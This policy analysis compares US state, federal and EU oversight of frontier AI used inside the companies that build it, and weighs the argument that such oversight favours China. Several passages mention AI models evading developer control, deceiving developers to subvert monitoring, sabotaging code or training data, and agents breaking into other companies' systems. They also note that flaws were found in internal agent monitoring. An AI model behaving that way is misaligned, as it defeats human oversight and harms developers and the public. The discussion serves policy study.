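# US and Chinese oversight of frontier AI used inside the companies that build it

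## In-house AI work and the objection that overseeing it favours China

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Engineers and researchers at American developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI use their company's newest model, sometimes before its release, to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have begun to demand information about this in-house use, and some proposals would let a government halt it. Opponents argue that such rules would slow Western companies but not their Chinese competitors. The strength of this objection depends on what each side's rules require, what the Chinese state can learn from its companies and order them to do, and how much a gap between Western and Chinese oversight would matter.

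### What counts as internal deployment

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. During training, large-scale computation sets the model's parameters. During testing, staff run the model to find out what it can do and how it fails. Internal deployment begins when the organisation relies on the model for real work. Release comes when outsiders, whether paying customers or the public, get access.

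Testing and internal deployment are hard to separate in practice. Staff may try a model on a few tasks, then on more, and come to depend on it without anyone having decided to deploy it. A model that speeds up work on its successor is both a research project and a working tool. Kwon and Casper therefore consider a functional test, under which duties would apply once the organisation relies on the system's work, or once the system gains access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. This test targets the right thing, but the regulator would depend on the company's own description of how it uses the system. A mechanical threshold, such as requiring a report once a company has used a set amount of computation to run a model, would be easier to check, but it might catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

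Some definitions of internal deployment include models that have already been released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside a lab, meaning tasks that shape its research, development or core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. This broader definition is useful because OpenAI's researchers used Codex, a coding tool the company also sells, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, and a definition limited to unreleased models would miss that. But the narrower definition has the advantage of isolating the period when nobody outside the company can examine the model at all. Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely during such a period, in the later stages of its development. The dispute over China is mostly about that period,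 so "internal deployment" has the narrower meaning from here on.

### Why in-house models raise separate concerns

AI companies add refusal training, content filters and usage limits to their public products. Internally, they often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because an unrestricted model is more useful for research and the users are employees.

Public and in-house systems also differ in their permissions. A member of the public cannot have a chatbot run code on the developer's servers, but an in-house research system may be able to read the company's codebase, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, with few people watching. Employees with the right access can also change the system's standing instructions. Kwon and Casper note that an insider could therefore cause harm, either deliberately or by writing a poor prompt.

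Regulators care about in-house AI mainly because companies use it to build further models. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. A model with this role could do damage that a public chatbot could not. If it pursued goals its developers never intended, or if an attacker had tampered with it, it might plant weaknesses in code, distort safety research or corrupt the next model's training data. These risks are theoretical, and an outsider would struggle to find evidence of a corrupted successor model. The evidence that in-house safeguards have flaws is firmer. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring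 its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

In-house AI is a problem for governments because it lacks the outside signals that a released product generates, such as user complaints, researchers' tests, news coverage and competitors' analysis. A regulator therefore learns of an in-house system when the company chooses to disclose it, when a law compels disclosure, or when something goes wrong. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. A regulator must establish that a company falls under the law before it can demand information, but it often lacks the facts needed to do so, which include how much computation went into a model, what it can do and how staff use it. Regulators in other industries have long had ways around this problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear plants, and drug companies must show the Food and Drug Administration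 their trial protocols before testing begins.

### The race objection

The race objection is the argument that overseeing Western developers' internal use would hand an advantage to Chinese developers who are not so constrained. Its advocates rarely set it out in full. It needs four premises:

1. Oversight of internal use slows a developer down.
2. Chinese developers face no comparable constraint.
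3. The slowdown could cost the West its lead in AI.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the dangers that oversight would reduce.

Suppose Western developers lead by *L* months, oversight delays them by *d* months, and Chinese developers face delays of *c* months over the same period. The lead afterwards is *L* − (*d* − *c*). For example, an eight-month lead shrinks to seven if the Western delay is two months and the Chinese delay is one. The objection holds only if *d* is well above zero, *c* is close to zero, and the difference is large relative to *L*. Even then it depends on a value judgement, since a shorter lead might be worth accepting for a lower chance of catastrophe.

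The best case for a large *d* comes from the writer Rohit Krishnan, in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He was answering Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in late 2025 for Astral Codex Ten, which estimated that the leading safety bills would cost 1 to 2% as much as training a model. Krishnan replies that direct cost is the wrong measure because rules bring "coordination friction", meaning that more people must agree before anything happens and the organisation tries fewer things each month. His example is Facebook, whose legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but in his view strains the business far more than that share suggests. This is an analogy, not a measurement, and Krishnan allows that Facebook presumably thinks the strain worthwhile. He also favours some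 rules, including whistleblower protection and adversarial testing before release.

Krishnan's argument applies with particular force to internal deployment, although he does not single it out. He writes that speed matters most if AI systems come to improve themselves. Such improvement would happen in-house, and if each month's research makes the next month's faster, an early delay sets a company back more than a late one of the same length. On this reasoning, a delay would do most harm to a company's position in the activity that worries regulators most. Krishnan gives little weight to self-improvement without human involvement. Those who give it more weight have stronger reasons both to want oversight and to fear the delays it could cause.

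Politicians tend to argue directly from the US lead over China and what depends on it. On 15 September 2026 the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said that under a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security, and that the companies "can self-regulate", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). President Trump wrote on 21 September that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and named China as the main threat, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had earlier made a similar claim about the stakes in an essay against AI safety regulation, where he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Krishnan thinks the stakes depend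 on what AI becomes. If it remains an ordinary technology, losing the race would leave America in roughly Europe's position, which he considers bearable, but if it becomes godlike, "losing is forever".

Hardly any of these statements mentions in-house use. Johnson was rejecting a moratorium. Amodei had just called on AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had echoed him, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A duty to report on in-house models every quarter would not stop work as a moratorium would, so an argument against a moratorium may not apply to it. In the same week, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took a position closer to this middle ground, saying that labs should answer for what they create but that America must stay ahead of China.

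The argument is also older than frontier AI. Mark Zuckerberg warned in 2018 that consent rules for facial recognition could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then at Facebook, contrasted the pressure to break up American technology companies with the likelihood that China would leave its own intact. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, collects these and similar cases from fights over competition and privacy law. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument into debates over AI safety. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz, Andreessen's firm, paid for a website that told Californians a bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund, Leading the Future, that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies it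 considered helpful to Chinese AI. The people making the argument often stand to gain from it, which is a reason to check its premises but not to reject them. Transformer also has a stake, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, concentrates on global catastrophic risk.

### Four meanings of "no comparable constraint"

Most of the disagreement about China turns on the second premise, and people who assert it do not all mean the same thing.

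Some who make this objection mean that China has no written rule. When David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defended the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, he complained that the order had bound American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". The claim is false for technology in general. AI Now Institute points out that China is not a regulatory vacuum, because it has a growing body of law on data protection and data security. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter from Navigating AI Risks, adds the example of a 2022 regulation that made companies submit security assessments of their recommendation algorithms to the government. But neither example concerns a model used only inside the company that built it. A country can regulate apps strictly and have no rule for in-house models, so the claim needs to be checked against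 the text of the Chinese measures that might cover them.

A second meaning is that rules exist but nobody enforces them. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) put this most bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They write that regulations "will be obeyed, more or less, in the United States" because courts and agencies enforce them, while the Chinese Communist Party will make sure its own side ignores them. Slowing everyone else while China speeds up then "generates net advantage for China". They are arguing against an international treaty on AI, and their evidence suits that argument. They cite China's record on trade agreements, German evasion of the Versailles Treaty, and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control, all cases of a government breaking a promise to other countries. These cases are weaker evidence about domestic rules that serve the Party's own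 purposes, and Beijing has shown that it will hurt its own companies to get its way. Its 2021 regulatory campaign wiped about $1 trillion off the market value of Chinese technology firms, according to the newsletter.

The phrase can also mean that the Chinese state does not know what its developers do in-house. American regulators have had this problem, for the reasons given above, and a Chinese official relying on published information would have it too. Yet those who use the race objection seldom suggest that Chinese labs hide their work from the state. OpenAI, for example, wrote of "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" in its comments on the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, as quoted by Transformer. If the Party has that much influence over developers, lack of knowledge is an unlikely reason for them to be unconstrained. It is unclear whether officials who could find out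 about a risky in-house system ever look for one.

Finally, there may be no practical limit on what a developer does, whatever the law says. On this point, the evidence as of late 2025 is against the objection. Alexander estimated then that the United States had about ten times China's computing power, and that the best-known Chinese models were made mostly with American chips that companies had stockpiled before export controls or smuggled in afterwards. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has named access to chips as his biggest barrier. A chip shortage belongs in *c* just as a regulation does, since both slow the developer. But it doesn't improve safety, because a lab with too few chips can still give its model unrestricted access to its servers. Companies may also limit themselves, for example by committing to stop work if a test shows a dangerous capability, and those limits can improve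 safety while slowing development.

Even if China has no written rule for in-house models, its developers may still be constrained in other ways. China could also have many relevant statutes without anybody checking what happens inside its labs.

### Five questions for comparing rules

Five questions allow a Californian statute to be compared with a Chinese regulation without labels such as "strict" or "light". *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law published in August 2026 by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives unusually complete answers to them. It is the kind of measure the race objection is aimed at.

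| Question | Answer in the blueprint |
|---|---|
| Does the rule cover a model before release? | Yes. "Deployment" includes internal use. The rule binds developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. |
| What triggers the duty? | Training a model of that size, and after that the calendar. Developers report every quarter on how far AI has automated their research, and within four business days of a material change. Incidents and whistleblowers can prompt extra examinations. |
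| Who sees what? | Federal examiners test models and inspect safety practices. Reports on automated research stay confidential. The public sees each developer's safety framework and an annual summary. |
| Who can stop the work? | Senior officials in named offices, by an emergency order. It takes effect at once and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. |
| What follows a breach? | Penalties, which only the government can impose. |

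Which companies a law covers and when its requirements take effect are separate questions. A law may apply to every company that trains a large model and still require nothing of them until the model goes on sale. Counting the operations used in training is a simple way to measure a model's size, but ARI concedes that it is a weak stand-in for capability, since better algorithms may let a smaller training run match today's frontier. ARI wants the regulator to revise the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually to define frontier models by what they can do.

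The answers also affect speed in different ways, which the race objection tends to treat as one. A quarterly report takes staff time. An examiner who may arrive at any moment probably changes how a lab organises its work, as Krishnan's argument about friction would predict. An order to halt delays work for as long as the halt lasts, and the blueprint would also have a developer pause further development or deployment while it and the government disputed whether a safeguard was adequate. If oversight does slow Western developers appreciably, these halts and pauses are the most likely cause.

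Such proposals were still under discussion in the autumn. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 26 October that ARI's framework would show the US government more of how AI is used to develop new models, and that a task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers. ARI presented the plan as a response to AI cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents.

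### Oversight and state access

Comparisons with China go wrong most easily when they confuse a government's power over a company with supervision of the company's AI. For safety purposes, oversight means that someone outside the project has a standing duty to look for specified dangers, and has the information and power to act on what they find. The examiners in ARI's blueprint fit this description. The plan models them on the Federal Reserve staff who continuously supervise the largest American banks, and it lists what they must look for, including the automation of AI research and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's ability to direct or stop it.

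State access differs from oversight. It is a government's ability to get information from a firm, or to direct it, when it chooses, and a government can have a great deal of it without anyone looking for AI dangers. China's antitrust actions against Alibaba and Tencent illustrate the difference. AI Now Institute reports that some scholars think Beijing used the threat of enforcement to bring the companies' business strategies into line with its industrial policy. On that reading, the state used its power over the firms for its own economic ends. The same power could stop a dangerous experiment, but only if someone in the government knew of the experiment, recognised the danger and had a reason to act.

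The US government also has access to its AI companies, and it used that access in 2026. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic, in what Dodge and Hochberg call "very vague language", to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew Mythos and Fable from public release. ARI, which takes the opposite side on regulation, also complains that the Trump administration has regularly prevented releases "based on unspecified criteria". Such an intervention can delay a company more than any reporting duty, and it may come without a published standard that the company could have met in advance.

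State access and oversight therefore affect different parts of the race objection's calculation. Party or government intervention that disrupts a Chinese lab's work adds to *c*, even if it makes nobody safer. Careful oversight of an American lab adds to *d*, possibly by very little. Of the two, only oversight is designed to reduce the dangers weighed in the fourth premise.

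## What California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require for internal models

By December 2026, three American states had passed laws that explicitly mention in-house use of frontier models. California's has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act carries much heavier penalties, but whether it covers a model that only its developer uses is still open to dispute.

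### One template, three states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first of the three state laws. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. Lawmakers in New York and Illinois reused most of its wording, so the three laws share their main definitions.

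All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or started training one is a frontier developer, even if the model is never sold. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Nearly all the duties concerning in-house use fall on large developers.

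The laws target catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. Such a risk can come from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so a model that has never left the company can pose one. However, the transparency report, the most detailed public document the laws require on any single model, is due only when a developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. A developer does not have to publish one for a model it keeps in-house.

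No state has published a count of the companies that meet these thresholds. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the firms covered in Illinois. Google and Meta far exceed the revenue threshold and have probably used enough computation to qualify, which would make at least four. Official lists should follow in 2027, when New York and Illinois begin registering developers. The definitions do not depend on nationality, so a Chinese company that crossed both thresholds would also be a large frontier developer. However, New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and an American attorney general would find it hard to collect a penalty from a company in China.

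### What California's law requires

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. This is the legal version of a frontier safety framework, in which a developer states which capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when they appear. The framework must address ten topics, three of which concern models before release. The developer must explain how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering. It must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from in-house use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how it reviews its safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

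The law lets each developer set its own standard, so a company with lax thresholds complies as long as it publishes them and keeps to them. Once published, a promise to pause in-house work when a test shows a dangerous capability is binding, because a developer that breaks its own framework is liable to a penalty. But the developer can change the promise if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

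SB 53 does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how deeply the company has built it into its systems or how far it relies on the results. If forty engineers use a new model every day for a month, one company might call that extensive use and another might call it a long test. The word appears only in the clause about reviewing safeguards before use, so Kwon and Casper overstate its role when they treat it as the threshold for the in-house duties. The duties to manage in-house risk and to send the state summaries of it apply to any "internal use". SB 53 does not define that phrase either, but a company would struggle to argue that daily use by its own staff falls outside it.

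The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from public records requests. A developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office in writing. Kwon and Casper describe the summaries as quarterly, which leaves out the second option. The law does not set how often or how thoroughly the developer must assess this risk, and it does not entitle the office to see the test results behind a summary. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk is a breach unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

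Developers, whatever their revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's reporting form must ask whether the incident involved in-house use. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If AI agents broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and nobody was hurt, their developer would probably have to report it only if the agents had also deceived the developer in this way.

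SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, who may be the state's best source on in-house models because they can report before an incident occurs. A developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who complained and share complaints with directors each quarter. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The weak point is that "covered employee" includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who sees an in-house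 model misbehave while using it may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a breach, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it.

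### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original and replaces it with California's template plus some additions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that earlier drafts included third-party audits and whistleblower protection, which were later dropped.

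Illinois restored both with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries of in-house risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
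| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
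| Power to halt in-house use | None | None | None |

Registration shows a regulator which companies it has to supervise. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three people who must answer the regulator's questions, but it does not list the company's models. New York's office can also write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for more information without new legislation.

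The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a start date of 1 January 2028 for the framework and the audits, but no separate date for the summaries of in-house risk. Read literally, the summaries clause applies from January 2027, a year before the framework that would set out how a company assesses that risk.

The Illinois audit is the largest departure from California's template. Every year a large developer must hire an outside firm with expertise in frontier model safety to check whether it complies with the law's section on frameworks, which includes the duties on in-house use. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require it to work on the developer's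 premises and forbid it to copy anything or take notes. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, and the law does not require the auditor to test a model itself. The Washington Examiner's description of this as "independent inspections of AI systems" is therefore an overstatement. A company whose framework sets weak limits on in-house use will pass the audit if it observes those limits. The public and the state also receive less information than the auditor. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and it may also redact the copy it gives the agency or the Attorney General on request.

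Law firms disagree about what the three laws amount to together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, since frontier developers operate in all three states, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The first description fits in-house models better, because the clauses on in-house use are almost identically worded and a company could send much the same summary to each regulator.

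### California's bills of September 2026

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California bills on outside checks of AI. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, outside bodies that assess a developer's safety measures. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits needed for compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

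These laws create a supply of licensed auditors for in-house safety work, but SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, not to hire an auditor. Until California's legislature adds an audit requirement like Illinois's, the laws will affect unreleased models only indirectly.

Newsom also acted without the legislature on 18 September, ordering state agencies to develop safety rules for AI in response to alarm over rogue AI incidents. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024. He had objected that the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size, without enough regard to whether it was deployed in a high-risk setting. That objection applies better to a product than to an in-house research system, which may be dangerous because it has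 access to its developer's own servers. The order imposes nothing on developers until the agencies finish the rules.

The governor had until 30 September to decide on the remaining bills. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), California is the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to adopt a framework for independent AI verification. The other laws promoted at the deadline in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) cover areas such as AI in dismissals and health care, the labelling of AI-generated material and the screening of gene synthesis orders. None concerns how a developer uses its own models.

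### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, focuses mainly on products that companies place on the market. Its rules for general-purpose AI have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which combine models with the software, tools and permissions that let people use them, and it applies differently to in-house use of each.

The Act applies to an AI system when a company places it on the market or puts it into service, and Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supply "for own use". Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act applies once a developer starts using a system in-house in the EU. But a company whose staff use the system only in San Francisco could argue that it has put nothing into service in the EU.

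Two exemptions cover research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. Since a company's own use counts as putting a system into service, this exemption should end once the company begins relying on the system. Article 2(6) excludes, with no time limit, systems that a developer builds specifically for scientific research and development and uses for that "sole purpose". Kwon and Casper read this second exemption narrowly, as covering things like models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the fault. They count using an in-house assistant to speed up work on the next commercial model as product development. The words "specifically" and "sole" support their reading, especially where the company later sells the same model, but Kwon and Casper describe these boundaries as untested.

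The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The text gives less support for applying these duties to in-house models, because Article 2(1)(a) mentions models only in connection with placing them on the market. However, under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service should be considered to have placed the model on the market. Most in-house models run inside such systems, since they need tools and access to be useful, so Kwon and Casper expect most of them to be covered. The same recital exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect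 people's rights. A developer might claim this exemption for its coding assistant, but the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so the exemption is little help to a frontier developer. Such a developer could argue more strongly that recitals guide the reading of a law without creating duties of their own, and that Article 2(1)(a) still mentions only placing a model on the market.

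The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out how providers of these models can meet their obligations under the AI Act. It applies only to models that already fall under the Act. Before a model reaches the market, a signatory must have a safety and security framework, which the Code treats as a high-level description of the signatory's processes. The signatory must assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", and run new evaluations when training computation, the computation used to run the model, or the model's tools and permissions cross set thresholds. It must also report serious incidents, such as major cybersecurity breaches, even if it never releases the model. The detailed Model Report, which includes evaluation results and a description of the model's capabilities, is due when the signatory places the model on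 the market.

Kwon and Casper infer that European regulators will see company policy and eventual accidents, but little about the capabilities of in-house models in between. This is in tension with their reading of Recital 97. If using a model in-house counts as placing it on the market, the company must also submit a Model Report. Regulators would then receive far more information about an unreleased model than California does, and Europe's regime for in-house models could be the most demanding of the four. If in-house use does not count, the Code may not cover the model at all, and Europe could have almost no requirements for in-house models.

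The European Union's fines can be much larger than the American ones. As adopted, the Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from 2 August 2026. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the limit is $300 million. The Commission may also require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Restriction, withdrawal and recall apply only to models on the market, but an order to reduce a risk could in principle change how a company runs a model in-house, if the Act covers that model at all.

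### Which gaps have narrowed

Kwon and Casper finished their analysis in January 2026, before New York's amendment and the Illinois law. They identified three gaps that could let in-house models escape oversight: unclear scope, checks made at fixed points in time, and regulators' lack of information.

The scope of these requirements is almost as unclear as before. Illinois lawmakers copied the word "extensively" without defining it. New York's office could define it by regulation once the state's law takes effect, so progress is most likely there.

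Fixed checks also remain a problem. An assessor can test one version of a released product, but staff can fine-tune an in-house system every day, connect it to new tools or copy it into several variants without ever reaching an obvious moment for a fresh assessment. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and modifies daily through February. By March its abilities may be quite different, yet the company can regard each small change as immaterial, and under all three state laws it uses its own criteria to decide which modifications call for new disclosures. The EU's Code ties reassessment to changes in the model, which is better in principle, but a provider has to update its safety case only when it has reasonable grounds to think the case no longer holds. Illinois's annual audit is also a periodic check, but it may help a little because the auditor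 examines the company's internal controls, and a control that works during the audit has some chance of working for the rest of the year.

Regulators' information gap has narrowed most, at least on paper. In January, Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in the California or New York laws for verifying what a company told the state. Illinois will have one from 2028. New York and Illinois will hold registers of large developers from 2027, which partly solves the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. California, where several of these companies have their headquarters, still has no register. None of the three states will routinely receive raw test results or a list of the models a company runs in-house.

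### Disclosure without a power to stop

The three state laws consist almost entirely of duties to disclose. If a summary showed California's Office of Emergency Services that an in-house model had begun to evade its developer's monitoring, the office could not order the company to switch the model off. New York's office also lacks that power. In both states, the Attorney General can seek only a penalty, and only if the company has broken the law. Truthfully reporting a danger does not break the law. SB 53 expressly allows California officials to pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but that provision does not mention the in-house summaries. New York's office may share both incident reports and summaries.

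The New York and Illinois registration rules forbid a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model without a current statement, but the regulator cannot reject a statement because a model is unsafe. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The strongest restraint in the state laws is the company's own framework. If the framework commits the company to halting in-house use under certain conditions, continuing that use under those conditions is a violation.

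No state law contains the orders to halt or compulsory pauses in ARI's blueprint, which limits how much these laws could slow a developer. They require developers only to write documents, report incidents, protect employees and, in Illinois from 2028, host auditors. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. An advocate of the race objection can still argue that having to put its in-house risks in writing will make a company more cautious, or that these laws are a first step towards stricter ones, and a count of legal duties would not capture either effect.

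There is little experience so far to settle the point. Nobody can enforce the New York and Illinois laws before January 2027, so California is the only one of the three states that could seek a penalty in 2026. The incident reports and in-house summaries under California's law, SB 53, are confidential. The first public information about how the system is working is due from 1 January 2027, when the state's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing an annual report with anonymous, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so its future depends partly on the federal government.

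## The US federal accord and the bills before Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of the frontier AI bills, so there was no federal equivalent of California's SB 53. The Trump administration relied instead on an executive order about early access to new models, on export controls, which it used against Anthropic in June, and on a voluntary accord with six companies. None of these requires a developer to report on a model that only its own staff use.

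### Early access and export controls

President Trump signed the executive order in the first days of June. It established voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Companies may give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

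The 30 days are counted back from the release date. If a developer's staff use a model for six months before customers get it, agencies would see it for the last month at most, and they would never see a model the company kept for internal use.

The Commerce Department soon went further than the order. On 12 June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of Transformer's weekly briefing, similarly describes a Senate licensing bill as formalising what the administration already does.

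Both interventions limited what customers could use. Export rules could in principle also apply inside a company, because they treat the transfer of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. An order applying the rules this way would restrict who could work with an in-house model, but would not require anyone to examine the model for dangers first.

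The episode also complicates the race objection. The government held up two leading models for 19 days using powers older than any of the AI bills. Someone who opposes a bill because it might cause delays should therefore compare it with this kind of intervention, not with a government that leaves developers alone.

### The September accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a non-binding accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. The signatories later agreed dates with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published the dates on 3 December.

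By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

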